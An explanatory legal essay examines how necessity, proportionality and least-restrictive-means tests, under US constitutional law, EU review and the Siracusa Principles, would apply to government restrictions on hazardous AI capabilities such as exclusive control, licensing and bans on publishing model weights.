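# Necessity, proportionality and least restrictive means as tests for restricting AI capabilities

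## What the tests ask, and what they are asked to judge

Courts and human rights bodies apply the tests of necessity, proportionality and least restrictive means when a government limits something people would otherwise have a right to do. Prussian administrative judges developed an early form of these tests in the late nineteenth century to limit police power, and constitutional courts in much of the world now use some version of them. Judges have since applied such tests to censorship, quarantine and financial sanctions, while restrictions on artificial intelligence are a newer subject.

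The hard cases concern hazardous capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do that could help cause mass harm, such as assisting with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. The heaviest restriction is exclusive control, a rule that only one holder, or very few, may possess or run such a capability. Suppose a government allows one named laboratory to run a model that can help design a pathogen, and requires every other developer, university and company to give the capability up. If one of them sues, a judge has to decide whether the rule protects the public well enough to justify excluding everyone else, and whether a milder measure would have protected the public just as well.

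### The four steps

Courts usually take four steps to decide whether a restriction on a right is justified, and the restriction must pass all of them. First, they ask whether the government's aim is important enough to justify limiting a right at all. Second, they ask whether the restriction advances that aim, which is called suitability. The third step is necessity, which requires that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim as well. In its strictest form, the least restrictive means test, the government must use the measure that burdens rights least among those that achieve the aim. The last step, balancing, weighs the gain from the restriction against the burden it imposes.

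The wording of the necessity step affects which alternatives count. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) gives the version used by Lord Reed, a British judge, who asked whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". Under that wording, a milder measure can count even if it works slightly less well.

Quarantine is a familiar example, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled on one in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005, available on BAILII). A Swedish court had ordered a man with HIV into compulsory isolation in hospital in February 1995, and the order was repeatedly extended until December 2001. Because he kept running away, he spent only about a year and a half of that time in hospital. The judges accepted the aim because HIV was plainly dangerous to public health, and neither side disputed that isolation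 could slow the spread of an infection. Sweden lost on necessity because its government gave no example of a milder measure that officials had considered and rejected in the seven years after the first order, though it described voluntary measures that had failed before then. There was also no sign that the man had infected anyone while at large. The Court held that isolation had not been a last resort and that so long an order also failed to strike a fair balance with his liberty. It added that the legal basis for isolation lapses once isolation stops being the last resort, so a government has to keep justifying it.

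Whether a measure is necessary also depends on the threat. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the four steps to a scheme that caps how much work AI-written submissions can impose on human reviewers, and concludes that one part of the scheme is unnecessary wherever simple limits on submissions would do. The differences are larger with hazardous capabilities. Refusing the request may be enough when an amateur asks a public chatbot for help with a pathogen, but refusals are nearly irrelevant against a foreign intelligence service that steals the model.

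### Who must prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Bedi (2021), writing about proportionality in Indian constitutional law, observes that this burden decisively affects outcomes. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. Deference is a court's willingness to accept the government's judgment of facts or risks in place of its own.

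Suppose the alternative to exclusive control is vetted access, which gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. If the evidence leaves the judge evenly split on whether vetted access would protect the public as well, the side with the burden of proof loses. That side could be the state, if it must prove that nothing milder would work, or the challenger, if they must prove that something milder would. Suppose instead that the judge is 60 percent sure vetted access would fall short. A state that has to show this on the balance of probabilities (the standard Canadian governments must meet when they limit a Charter right) wins, but a state that has to leave little room for doubt loses on the same evidence. A deferential court might ask only whether the government's own estimate was reasonable. Judges seldom put numbers on any of this, but the result still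 depends on who has to prove the point, how sure the judge must be, and how much the court defers to the government.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm, but argued that the legislature could make a predictive judgment from competing psychological studies. The Court answered that a milder test allowed such latitude, but strict scrutiny, the most demanding US constitutional test, did not. Under strict scrutiny the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", so ambiguous proof is not enough, though the same studies might have been sufficient under the milder test.

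In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court split over how far to defer to the Treasury, which had barred Britain's financial sector from dealing with an Iranian bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Five justices found it arbitrary to single out one bank when comparable banks posed the same risk. Four gave the Treasury a wide margin of judgment and found the order proportionate.

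Rival AI proposals in the United States also differ on who bears the burden of proof. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the Ban Superintelligence Act would require laboratories to obtain permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before working on "advanced" AI, so a developer would have to satisfy the state first. The AI company Anthropic has reportedly offered lawmakers a draft that, according to *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026), would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, so the state would have to establish the danger before it stepped in. These burdens apply when the state enforces the statute. If a developer challenged the permit law itself in court, the state might have to justify the law, and how thoroughly would depend on which right the developer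 could invoke.

### The range of restrictions

A necessity argument is always a comparison, so it matters what else a government could do. From lightest to heaviest, the main options are these:

| Measure | What it involves | Who can still use the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | The developer discloses what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests | Everyone |
| Monitoring use | The developer checks records of use for signs of misuse | Everyone, with less privacy |
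| Refusing some requests | Safeguards block or limit help in risky areas | Everyone, for permitted purposes |
| Vetted access | Someone checks each user's identity and purpose | Approved users |
| Withholding weights | The developer keeps the model weights, the numbers learned in training, and lets others use the model only through its own service | The developer's customers |
| Licensing | A regulator must approve training or release in advance | License holders and those they serve |
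| Exclusive control | The state reserves the capability to one holder or a very few | The chosen holder |

The order is rough, because withholding weights barely affects an ordinary customer but greatly restricts a researcher who wants to modify the model.

Developers already combine several of these measures. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a model with strong cybersecurity and biology skills, lists a published report of safety results, 30-day data retention for safety monitoring, and access for vetted organisations only. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model more broadly as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched a vetted programme for security work in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April the company planned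 to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to its biology programme to give details of their organisation and what they propose to do.

The available measures can change quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and instead gave access to a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported a public version with safeguards. If a government had ordered the model withheld in April, it might have had a good argument that this was necessary, but the argument might have become weak by June, assuming the safeguards worked.

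Licensing is the most burdensome measure with long precedent in other industries. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a scheme in which companies demonstrate safety through testing and threat analysis before a regulator lets them proceed, as with US aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear reactor permits. A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would instead put a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

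### The argument over a single holder

Defenders of exclusive control argue from how bad the worst case could be. If a capability could help someone start an epidemic, one careless or hostile holder may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and each additional holder increases the risk of theft or error. Governments also tend to regulate after the first disaster. Mark and Scher note that the US created its aviation regulator after a mid-air collision in 1956, and that financial reform came only after unemployment had peaked in the Great Recession. They argue that regulating after a disaster may be too late for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

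Mark and Scher's main precedent is nuclear secrecy. Around the start of the Second World War, physicists chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it for key experiments. The Atomic Energy Act later gave secrecy a legal basis. Mark and Scher point out that there have been no widely publicised reports of a non-state group possessing a nuclear weapon. The precedent is weak support for a single holder, because nine states have the bomb and the policies Mark and Scher analyse are licensing and classified research, neither of which gives everything to one owner.

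Opponents worry that sole control is itself dangerous. If one bad holder is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chosen holder could be the bad one, and nobody else would have comparable tools to resist it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the distribution of decision-making power as a benefit of models whose weights are widely available, and exclusive control gives up that benefit entirely. Opponents also have reason to be suspicious because such proposals have a long history. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or security. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) adds that the US government's power to sanction AI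 companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

A court would weigh most of this at the balancing step, along with the loss to defenders who use the same capability to find and fix security flaws. But part of it belongs under suitability, because if concentrating a capability creates a new risk of disaster, the state may have trouble showing that its rule reduces the danger at all.

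### Marginal risk

The benefit of a restriction depends on marginal risk, the danger a capability adds to what people can already do with other tools. Restricting a model that only repeats instructions anyone can find in a library protects almost nobody, but the benefit may be large if the model gets novices past a step where they normally fail.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open models, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and identifies the defences that exist without them. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that releasing the weights adds, judges how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research was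 insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. This makes it harder for a government that carries the burden of proof to justify a restriction.

The choice of baseline can also decide the answer. Each new release may look nearly harmless compared with last month's models, even as the total danger grows. If the baseline is a world with no AI, the same release may look alarming, even though banning it would change little because similar models would remain in use. The risk can also change after release. The 2026 framework warns that later fine-tuning (further training by users) can weaken a model's safeguards. It also uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of how better reasoning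 makes misuse more practical when a model can still be jailbroken, meaning that users can get help its safeguards are meant to refuse.

### Whom the tests bind

All these requirements apply to governments. The First Amendment to the US Constitution begins "Congress shall make no law". The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which interpret the limits on rights in a major human rights treaty, place the burden of justifying a limitation on the state. According to *Proportionality Balancing*, a typical case begins when someone shows that a government measure appears, at first sight, to have infringed a right.

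The tests do not apply to a laboratory that withholds its own model, unless the state requires or directs it to do so. Anthropic did not have to show that withholding Mythos Preview was the least restrictive means of preventing cyberattacks. The tests can apply to the export controls that later interrupted access to its successor, Mythos 5, because the US government imposed them.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that online platforms should restrict AI agents acting for users only where the restriction is suitable, necessary and proportionate, partly to stop platforms from using their control over access to shut out competitors. The constitutional tests do not impose this standard on private companies.

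Voluntary safeguards by companies can still weaken a government's case for a restriction. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court pointed to the video game industry's voluntary rating system when it found that California had not shown a substantial need for its law. A developer's own refusals and identity checks could serve the same purpose in a challenge to exclusive control, because the state would have to show that milder measures like these, already in use, are inadequate.

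## Legal texts: US strict and intermediate scrutiny

US courts usually apply one of two tests to restrictions on speech. Strict scrutiny, which California failed in *Brown*, applies to laws that single out speech for its content. Intermediate scrutiny applies mostly to laws that have another purpose but burden speech incidentally. If a law burdens no protected speech, courts generally uphold it if it has a rational basis. Lawyers disagree about which of these three standards would apply to a restriction on AI, and the answer determines how much a government would have to prove about less restrictive alternatives.

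| | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Required aim | A compelling interest | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech |
| Required fit | Narrow tailoring | No substantially greater burden on speech than the government needs |
| Milder alternatives | The government must use the least restrictive means that works | The government may pass over a somewhat milder measure |
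| Main decisions | *Sable*, *Playboy*, *Brown* | *O'Brien*, *Ward*, *Turner* |

### Strict scrutiny

Judges developed strict scrutiny case by case, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) has restated it. A law that regulates speech by subject is presumed unconstitutional unless the government proves that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests".

Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and a challenger would probably concede that. But under *Brown*, the government must also identify an "actual problem", so officials would need evidence of the restricted model's marginal risk.

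Narrow tailoring concerns how closely the law fits that problem. Mark and Scher explain that the law may restrict neither more nor less speech than the interest requires. An order that took a general-purpose model offline because of its skill with pathogens would cover too much, since most people use it for harmless things. The order would cover too little if it bound one American laboratory while anyone could download an equally skilled foreign model. The fit does not have to be exact. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, even though their committees could still ask.

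The least restrictive means requirement comes from cases such as *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989). Congress had banned indecent commercial telephone messages to protect children. The Court said that the government may regulate the content of protected speech for a compelling reason if it chooses "the least restrictive means to further the articulated interest". It struck down the ban because federal regulators had already developed milder measures, including access codes and payment by credit card, and Congress had made no findings that these would fail.

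*Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006), by UCLA law professor Adam Winkler, covers every strict scrutiny decision that federal district courts, appeals courts and the Supreme Court published between 1990 and 2003. Judges upheld the law in about 30 percent of the applications, although lawyers often call strict scrutiny "fatal in fact". The rate was only about 22 percent in applications involving free speech. Federal laws survived more often than state or local ones. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they are more than twenty years old, leave out unpublished rulings, and cover only the laws people happened to challenge. Still, they suggest that a government defending an AI restriction under strict scrutiny would be likely, but not certain, to lose.

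### Intermediate scrutiny

In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card at a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. It reasoned that the government needed the cards to run the draft, regardless of the message someone meant to send by burning one. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), by three law professors, quotes the resulting test. The law must further an important or substantial interest that is unrelated to suppressing expression, and the incidental restriction on speech must be "no greater than is essential" to that interest.

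The Court has since read "essential" more loosely than the word alone suggests, so the government need not use the least restrictive means. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), it let New York City require performers in Central Park to use the city's sound technician, although the city might have controlled the noise in less restrictive ways. It took the same approach in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) to a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations.

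*Turner* also requires the government to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its law will relieve them in a direct and material way. When the case returned in 1997, the Court upheld the law five to four and deferred to Congress's predictions about the television market, for which Congress had gathered substantial evidence. This standard is much more generous to legislatures than the one in *Brown*, but they still need a record of evidence to support their predictions.

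A law can also fail intermediate scrutiny, the milder test. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics because the state had not seriously tried less intrusive tools already available to it. The state had to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, not just that a buffer zone was easier to enforce.

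*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) widened the use of intermediate scrutiny. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. Earlier decisions had applied strict scrutiny to federal laws that restricted adults' access to such material in order to keep it from children, and the three dissenters wanted to do the same here. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see this material, so a check that keeps them out burdens adults only incidentally. It upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny without requiring Texas to prove that content filters would work less well.

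A government could use *Paxton* to defend a law that requires developers to check who their users are. The reasoning applies most easily when the excluded people have no right to the help they want, as with someone planning an attack. It applies less well to a legitimate microbiologist who fails the check, or to exclusive control, which keeps out even qualified people.

### Proving that a milder measure would fail

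Under strict scrutiny, a challenger only has to offer a plausible, less restrictive alternative, and the government then has to prove that it would not work. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). The law in that case required cable operators to fully scramble sexual channels or confine them to late-night hours, because the picture sometimes leaked through to homes that had not subscribed. The alternative was to block a channel free of charge for any household that asked. Fewer than one in 200 households had asked, which could mean that few parents were worried or that few had heard of the option, and the evidence did not show which. The government lost because it had not proved that a well-publicised version of the option would fail.

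In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court phrased the burden a little differently and required the government to prove that the alternatives would be less effective than the law. This wording helps a government defending exclusive control, because it can argue that every extra holder adds at least some risk. But the Court thought that filters on home computers might protect children better than the heavier measure, criminal penalties for websites, partly because filters could also block pages from abroad. A challenger could similarly argue that screening synthetic DNA orders works against users of every model, including foreign ones, while exclusive control binds only the developers that a US court can reach.

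### Predictions about national security

The most useful precedent for the government is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. Federal law prohibits giving designated foreign terrorist organisations material support, including training and expert advice, and the Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. The government argued that even peaceful help frees up resources for violence and makes a group look more legitimate. The majority deferred to Congress and the State Department on this, and said that a government trying to prevent harm in foreign affairs need not link "all the pieces in the puzzle". The dissenters saw little evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would lead to attacks.

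Mark and Scher draw on *Holder* to argue that a harm can be speculative and still support a compelling interest. They compare releasing a dangerous open model to supporting a terrorist group, because both would save attackers resources. They expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

The comparison with *Holder* has limits. The law in that case covered help given to named groups or in coordination with them, and the majority left open whether Congress could restrict independent speech. Publishing a model for anyone to download looks more like independent speech. The Court also deferred to the government on how terrorist organisations behave, a subject the State Department knows better than a judge or a charity does. With a new AI model, the developer's test results may be better than any evidence the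 government has, which would give a judge less reason to defer. In *Paxton*, the Court itself called *Holder* an unusual application of strict scrutiny.

### Whether a model is speech

All of this assumes that an AI restriction burdens speech. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that limits on publishing weights generally do not. Programmers write source code partly so that other people can read it, and several courts have protected it for that reason. Weights are billions of numbers that control what a computer does, and even a skilled engineer has to run the model or analyse it with sophisticated tools to learn what it can do. Mark and Scher agree and compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They read the withdrawn appeal ruling in *Bernstein* as denying protection to object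 code, although Rozenshtein says the judges left that question open.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, treats a language model as a compilation of speech. Its developers choose which texts to include and how much weight to give them, much as an editor would, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read the weights, since they cannot read the etchings on a CD either.

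The First Amendment protects a CD because of the song it plays, so the CD comparison helps Paradis only if a language model's output is also protected. The point about editing is stronger, but it fits some laws better than others. A law that told developers which political texts to train on would override their editorial choices, while a law that blocked release because a model had helped testers design a pathogen would have little to do with those choices. Paradis would still apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development or distribution of language models in general.

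Paradis also limits the argument to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding gets only the protection given to ordinary scientific data. A specialised biological design tool might therefore be easier to restrict than a chatbot that is less useful to an attacker.

The dispute over outputs is closer. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking. Salib reasons that the model has no constitutional rights, and a company has speech rights only through the people in it. The developer has often never thought about the subject, and Salib compares it to a parent, who does not speak through a child's words. The user asked because they did not know the answer. Salib still gives outputs some protection, because people have an interest in listening to them and use them as tools for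 their own speech, but courts would apply intermediate scrutiny or something weaker.

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies instead on the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from China until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Barthold argues that if Americans have a right to receive a foreign government's propaganda, they must have a right to receive text from a machine. The paper adds that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails, and that *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) protects similar choices by social media companies.

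*Lamont* is a problem for Salib because the listener won even though he only had to return a postcard. But the government in *Lamont* was worried about what readers would come to believe, whereas with a pathogen protocol it is worried that the protocol works. Most of the laws Barthold attacks, such as bans on AI companions for minors and on professional advice from AI, are closer to *Lamont* in this respect than a limit on weapons help would be.

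Few judges have ruled on whether AI output is speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida rejected the defendants' request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that view.

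Mark and Scher often agree with Salib, but they disagree on this point. They think the First Amendment probably protects outputs when a person uses the model as a tool for expression, and that the listener's interest is perhaps the most compelling argument for protection. They also accept that safety rules on biological threats will probably require filtering text by subject, which could trigger strict scrutiny.

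The level of scrutiny may also depend on the hazard. A model that explains how to culture a virus produces text, and in *Holder* the Court refused to treat training and advice as mere conduct. Few people would call it speech when a model breaks into a hospital's network on its own. Limits on biological advice might therefore face strict scrutiny, while limits on autonomous hacking might face a milder test or none, even if the same model does both.

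Mark and Scher think the algorithms used in training are probably protected, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other. A limit on computing power would leave people free to publish and discuss those algorithms. Barthold's counterexample is a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983 because it fell on newspapers in particular, though a general tax on ink would have been allowed. A cap on the computing power used for training falls between the two, because it singles out AI, but developers also train AI models on proteins and weather.

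Both camps would accept some narrow rules. Paradis finds support in existing law for banning AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs or for murder for hire. Salib, Rozenshtein and their Lawfare co-authors say that courts have long allowed limits on speech that is integral to crime. The two camps disagree about broader rules that apply before anyone has tried to commit a crime, which Salib considers the most effective kind. Salib warns that a safety law narrowed to survive strict scrutiny will deliver far less safety.

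### Licences, weights and a single holder

A licence is probably the easiest of the heavy restrictions to defend. If the model is protected speech, requiring permission before its release is a prior restraint. Courts allow such licensing if it has safeguards, which Mark and Scher list as clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They add that a scheme may not need these safeguards if it is neutral about content and regulates only the time, place or manner of speech. Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm to stop publication.

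Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any scheme to license them should include First Amendment protections. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are protected but give similar advice, because a law that assumes strong protection is less likely to end up in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a revised version of their paper, says the First Amendment may protect algorithms or outputs to some degree without ruling out regulation.

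This seems sensible for licensing. A regulator with good reasons for its refusals loses little by publishing its standards and deciding on time. Courts are also hard to predict here. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The legality of a ban on publishing weights depends more on whether Rozenshtein or Paradis is right about speech. On Rozenshtein's view, most such bans would fall outside the First Amendment, though it might still protect someone who publishes weights mainly as a protest. If Paradis is right, the government would have to prove that milder measures fail, and the drafting of the ban would matter a great deal. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have limited the release of a large model only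 if its developer could not reasonably rule out certain extreme capabilities. The Lawfare article compares such a rule to a ban on fires during a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The article concedes that a state would fail even the milder test if it rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them. A flat ban on all open weights would be harder to justify than SB 1047, because it would also cover models that pose no unusual danger.

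Exclusive control is the hardest to defend under either test. Vagle's approach does not help much, because clear standards and prompt decisions are of little use to an applicant when the only place is taken. Rozenshtein's argument is also somewhat weaker here, because it relies partly on most people using models through a company's service and not needing the weights. If the single holder keeps the capability to itself, those people lose access too, and Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights may violate users' rights if it stops them from using the model.

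Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to prove that allowing a second or third carefully vetted holder would defeat the restriction's purpose. It might face the same argument under intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen*, the state had to show that substantially less burdensome measures would fail, and admitting one additional secure laboratory would burden that laboratory substantially less than excluding it.

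The choice of who holds the capability could also trigger strict scrutiny. Laws that favour one speaker over another face that test if the favouritism reflects a content preference. If an administration gave the capability to a company whose chatbot's answers matched the administration's politics, rivals could easily argue that the choice reflected such a preference. Choosing the holder by published security criteria would reduce that risk. A rule based only on ownership might also reduce it, as the Court's use of intermediate scrutiny in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) suggests.

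### The ruling on California's AB 2013

Even light measures can face a serious legal test. AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued and asked for a preliminary injunction to block enforcement of the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request in early March.

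*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains how Bernal chose the test. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that force someone to say something specific, but they are more lenient with commercial speech. Bernal found that the summaries probably counted as commercial because they help people compare models on the market. The most lenient standard, from the *Zauderer* case, covers factual and uncontroversial disclosures. Bernal did not use it, because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it beyond misleading advertising. Instead, he used the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

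Bernal did not decide whether AB 2013 meets that test. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes the conclusion that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

xAI lost at this stage because the evidence was limited, although the government normally has to justify limits on commercial speech. In *Ashcroft*, by contrast, the Supreme Court held that challengers should win a preliminary injunction unless the government had shown that their proposed alternatives were less effective. That case involved strict scrutiny, which may explain the difference. A developer challenging an AI restriction would still benefit from presenting specific evidence from the start.

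The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a brief that supports Bernal's ruling and argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

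The case will not settle whether model weights are speech, because AB 2013 makes companies publish ordinary text. It could still affect a later case about exclusive control, because if courts strike down disclosure laws, a government will have fewer mild measures available and could more easily argue that it needs a severe one.

A suit in Minnesota comes closer to testing a capability ban. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that xAI had challenged the state's new law against "nudification" tools, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Techdirt condemned the tools but called the law badly drafted and far too broad.

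### Right-to-compute laws

A legislature can also write strict scrutiny into a statute, as Montana did in 2025 with its Right to Compute Act. Under the act, government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "limited to those demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The definition of computational resources includes software, algorithms and machine learning.

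This lets a developer in Montana skip the argument over speech. The developer would only have to show that the state had restricted the use of computing for a lawful purpose, and the state would then have to show that the restriction was necessary. The state might use the phrase "for lawful purposes" to claim that its own ban had made the purpose unlawful. A court would probably reject that reading, since the act would then protect nothing.

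Montana was the first state to pass such a law. Lawmakers in New Hampshire have proposed a similar constitutional amendment, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts conservative bills for state legislatures, has published a model version. The Montana act binds only state and local government, so a valid federal order for exclusive control would override it. The legislature could also repeal the act, or exempt a particular AI law from it, by an ordinary vote.

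## Legal texts: the Siracusa Principles and EU proportionality review

Much of the US argument depends on whether an AI model counts as speech. That question matters less in the European Union, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects businesses and scientific research. International human rights law falls in between, because its main treaty on civil liberties protects expression and privacy but gives companies no right to trade.

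### Who wrote the Siracusa Principles

That treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. It lets governments limit several rights when this is "necessary" for aims such as national security or public health, but does not define the word. In the years before 1984, governments in Argentina, Chile, India and elsewhere declared states of emergency during political unrest. The Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, had not yet decided enough cases to show how far such governments could go. Habibi (2025) explains in *Informal Consensus-Building as an Emerging Praxis in International Human Rights Law* that several legal organisations wanted to fill this gap.

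Thirty-one specialists met in Siracusa, Sicily, in the spring of 1984 and agreed on the Principles within days. Most worked in Europe or the United States. They ran out of time before defining an "arbitrary" limitation, and lawyers still regard the missing definition as one of the main gaps in the text.

No state signed the Principles, so they are not binding by themselves. They became widely known partly because the Dutch government, which had sent an official to the meeting, asked for them to be circulated as an official United Nations document, *Status of the International Covenants on Human Rights* (1984). The drafters wrote in the introduction that they were describing existing law, except where they used "should" instead of "shall". None of the paragraphs discussed below uses "should".

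Lawyers disagree about how much weight the Principles carry. In 2020 the International Commission of Jurists, one of the original sponsors, said they amounted to customary international law, which binds states without their signing a treaty. Habibi and other health lawyers had called them "non-binding but authoritative". The second description seems safer, because customary law comes from what states do and accept as law, and the drafters acted as independent experts. The Principles are still influential. The Human Rights Committee cited them in its 2001 guidance on emergencies, and in *Ilyasov v. Kazakhstan* (2014) both sides relied on them in arguing over a man's right to enter the country.

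A developer's lawyer could therefore use the Principles to interpret the Covenant, but would need to base a claim on the Covenant itself. Such a claim would achieve little in a US court, because the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a declaration that its main provisions are not self-executing, so judges cannot enforce them without further legislation.

### What a state has to show

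In the earlier example, one laboratory has the sole right to run a model that can help design pathogens. Paragraph 7 of the Principles forbids applying a limitation arbitrarily, so officials would need a reason for preferring that laboratory to equally secure rivals. Under paragraph 8, people must be able to challenge any abuse of the rule and obtain a remedy. A secret order that no court could review would fail this requirement, even if the danger was real. Paragraph 9 prohibits discrimination, such as choosing the laboratory for its owners' political opinions.

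Under paragraph 10 of the United Nations text of the Siracusa Principles, a "necessary" limitation must rest on a ground recognised by the relevant article of the Covenant, respond to "a pressing public or social need", pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. The assessment must use objective considerations, so a minister's sincere belief that a model is dangerous is not enough. To show a pressing need, the government would also have to produce evidence of the model's marginal risk.

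Under the least restrictive means test in paragraph 11 of the Siracusa Principles, a state may use "no more restrictive means than are required" to achieve its purpose. The Human Rights Committee's version, from its guidance on freedom of movement, requires a measure to be the "least intrusive instrument amongst those which might achieve the desired result" (quoted in Shirane (2021), *Guidelines for stakeholders to monitor violations of the International Covenant*). The word "might" slightly favours the challenger, since it suggests that a milder measure can count without being certain to work.

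Paragraph 12 puts the burden of justification on the state. For restrictions on expression, the Committee's *General Comment No. 34* (2011) requires a government to show the precise nature of the threat "in specific and individualized fashion", and a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. This is much less deferential than the US Supreme Court was in *Holder*. A rule against publishing model weights would have difficulty meeting this standard, because the harm depends on what some unknown person later does with them. The government's case would be easier if testers had already used the model in question to produce a working protocol.

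### Which rights the Covenant protects

An AI restriction could affect several Covenant rights, and the grounds on which a state may limit them differ.

| Covenant right | A restriction that could affect it | Security and safety grounds for limiting it |
|---|---|---|
| Expression and information (Article 19) | A ban on publishing weights, or on a model explaining certain topics | National security, public order, public health |
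| Privacy (Article 17) | Identity checks and stored records of conversations | No list, but the interference may not be unlawful or arbitrary |
| Association (Article 22) | A rule that stops researchers from forming a group to build an open model | National security, public safety, public order, public health |

Although the wording differs, the Committee has consistently applied the same requirements to limitations across the Covenant, according to *United Nation Cybercrime Treaty Negotiations*. Shirane also explains that an unnecessary or disproportionate invasion of privacy counts as arbitrary, so the necessity test applies under Article 17 too.

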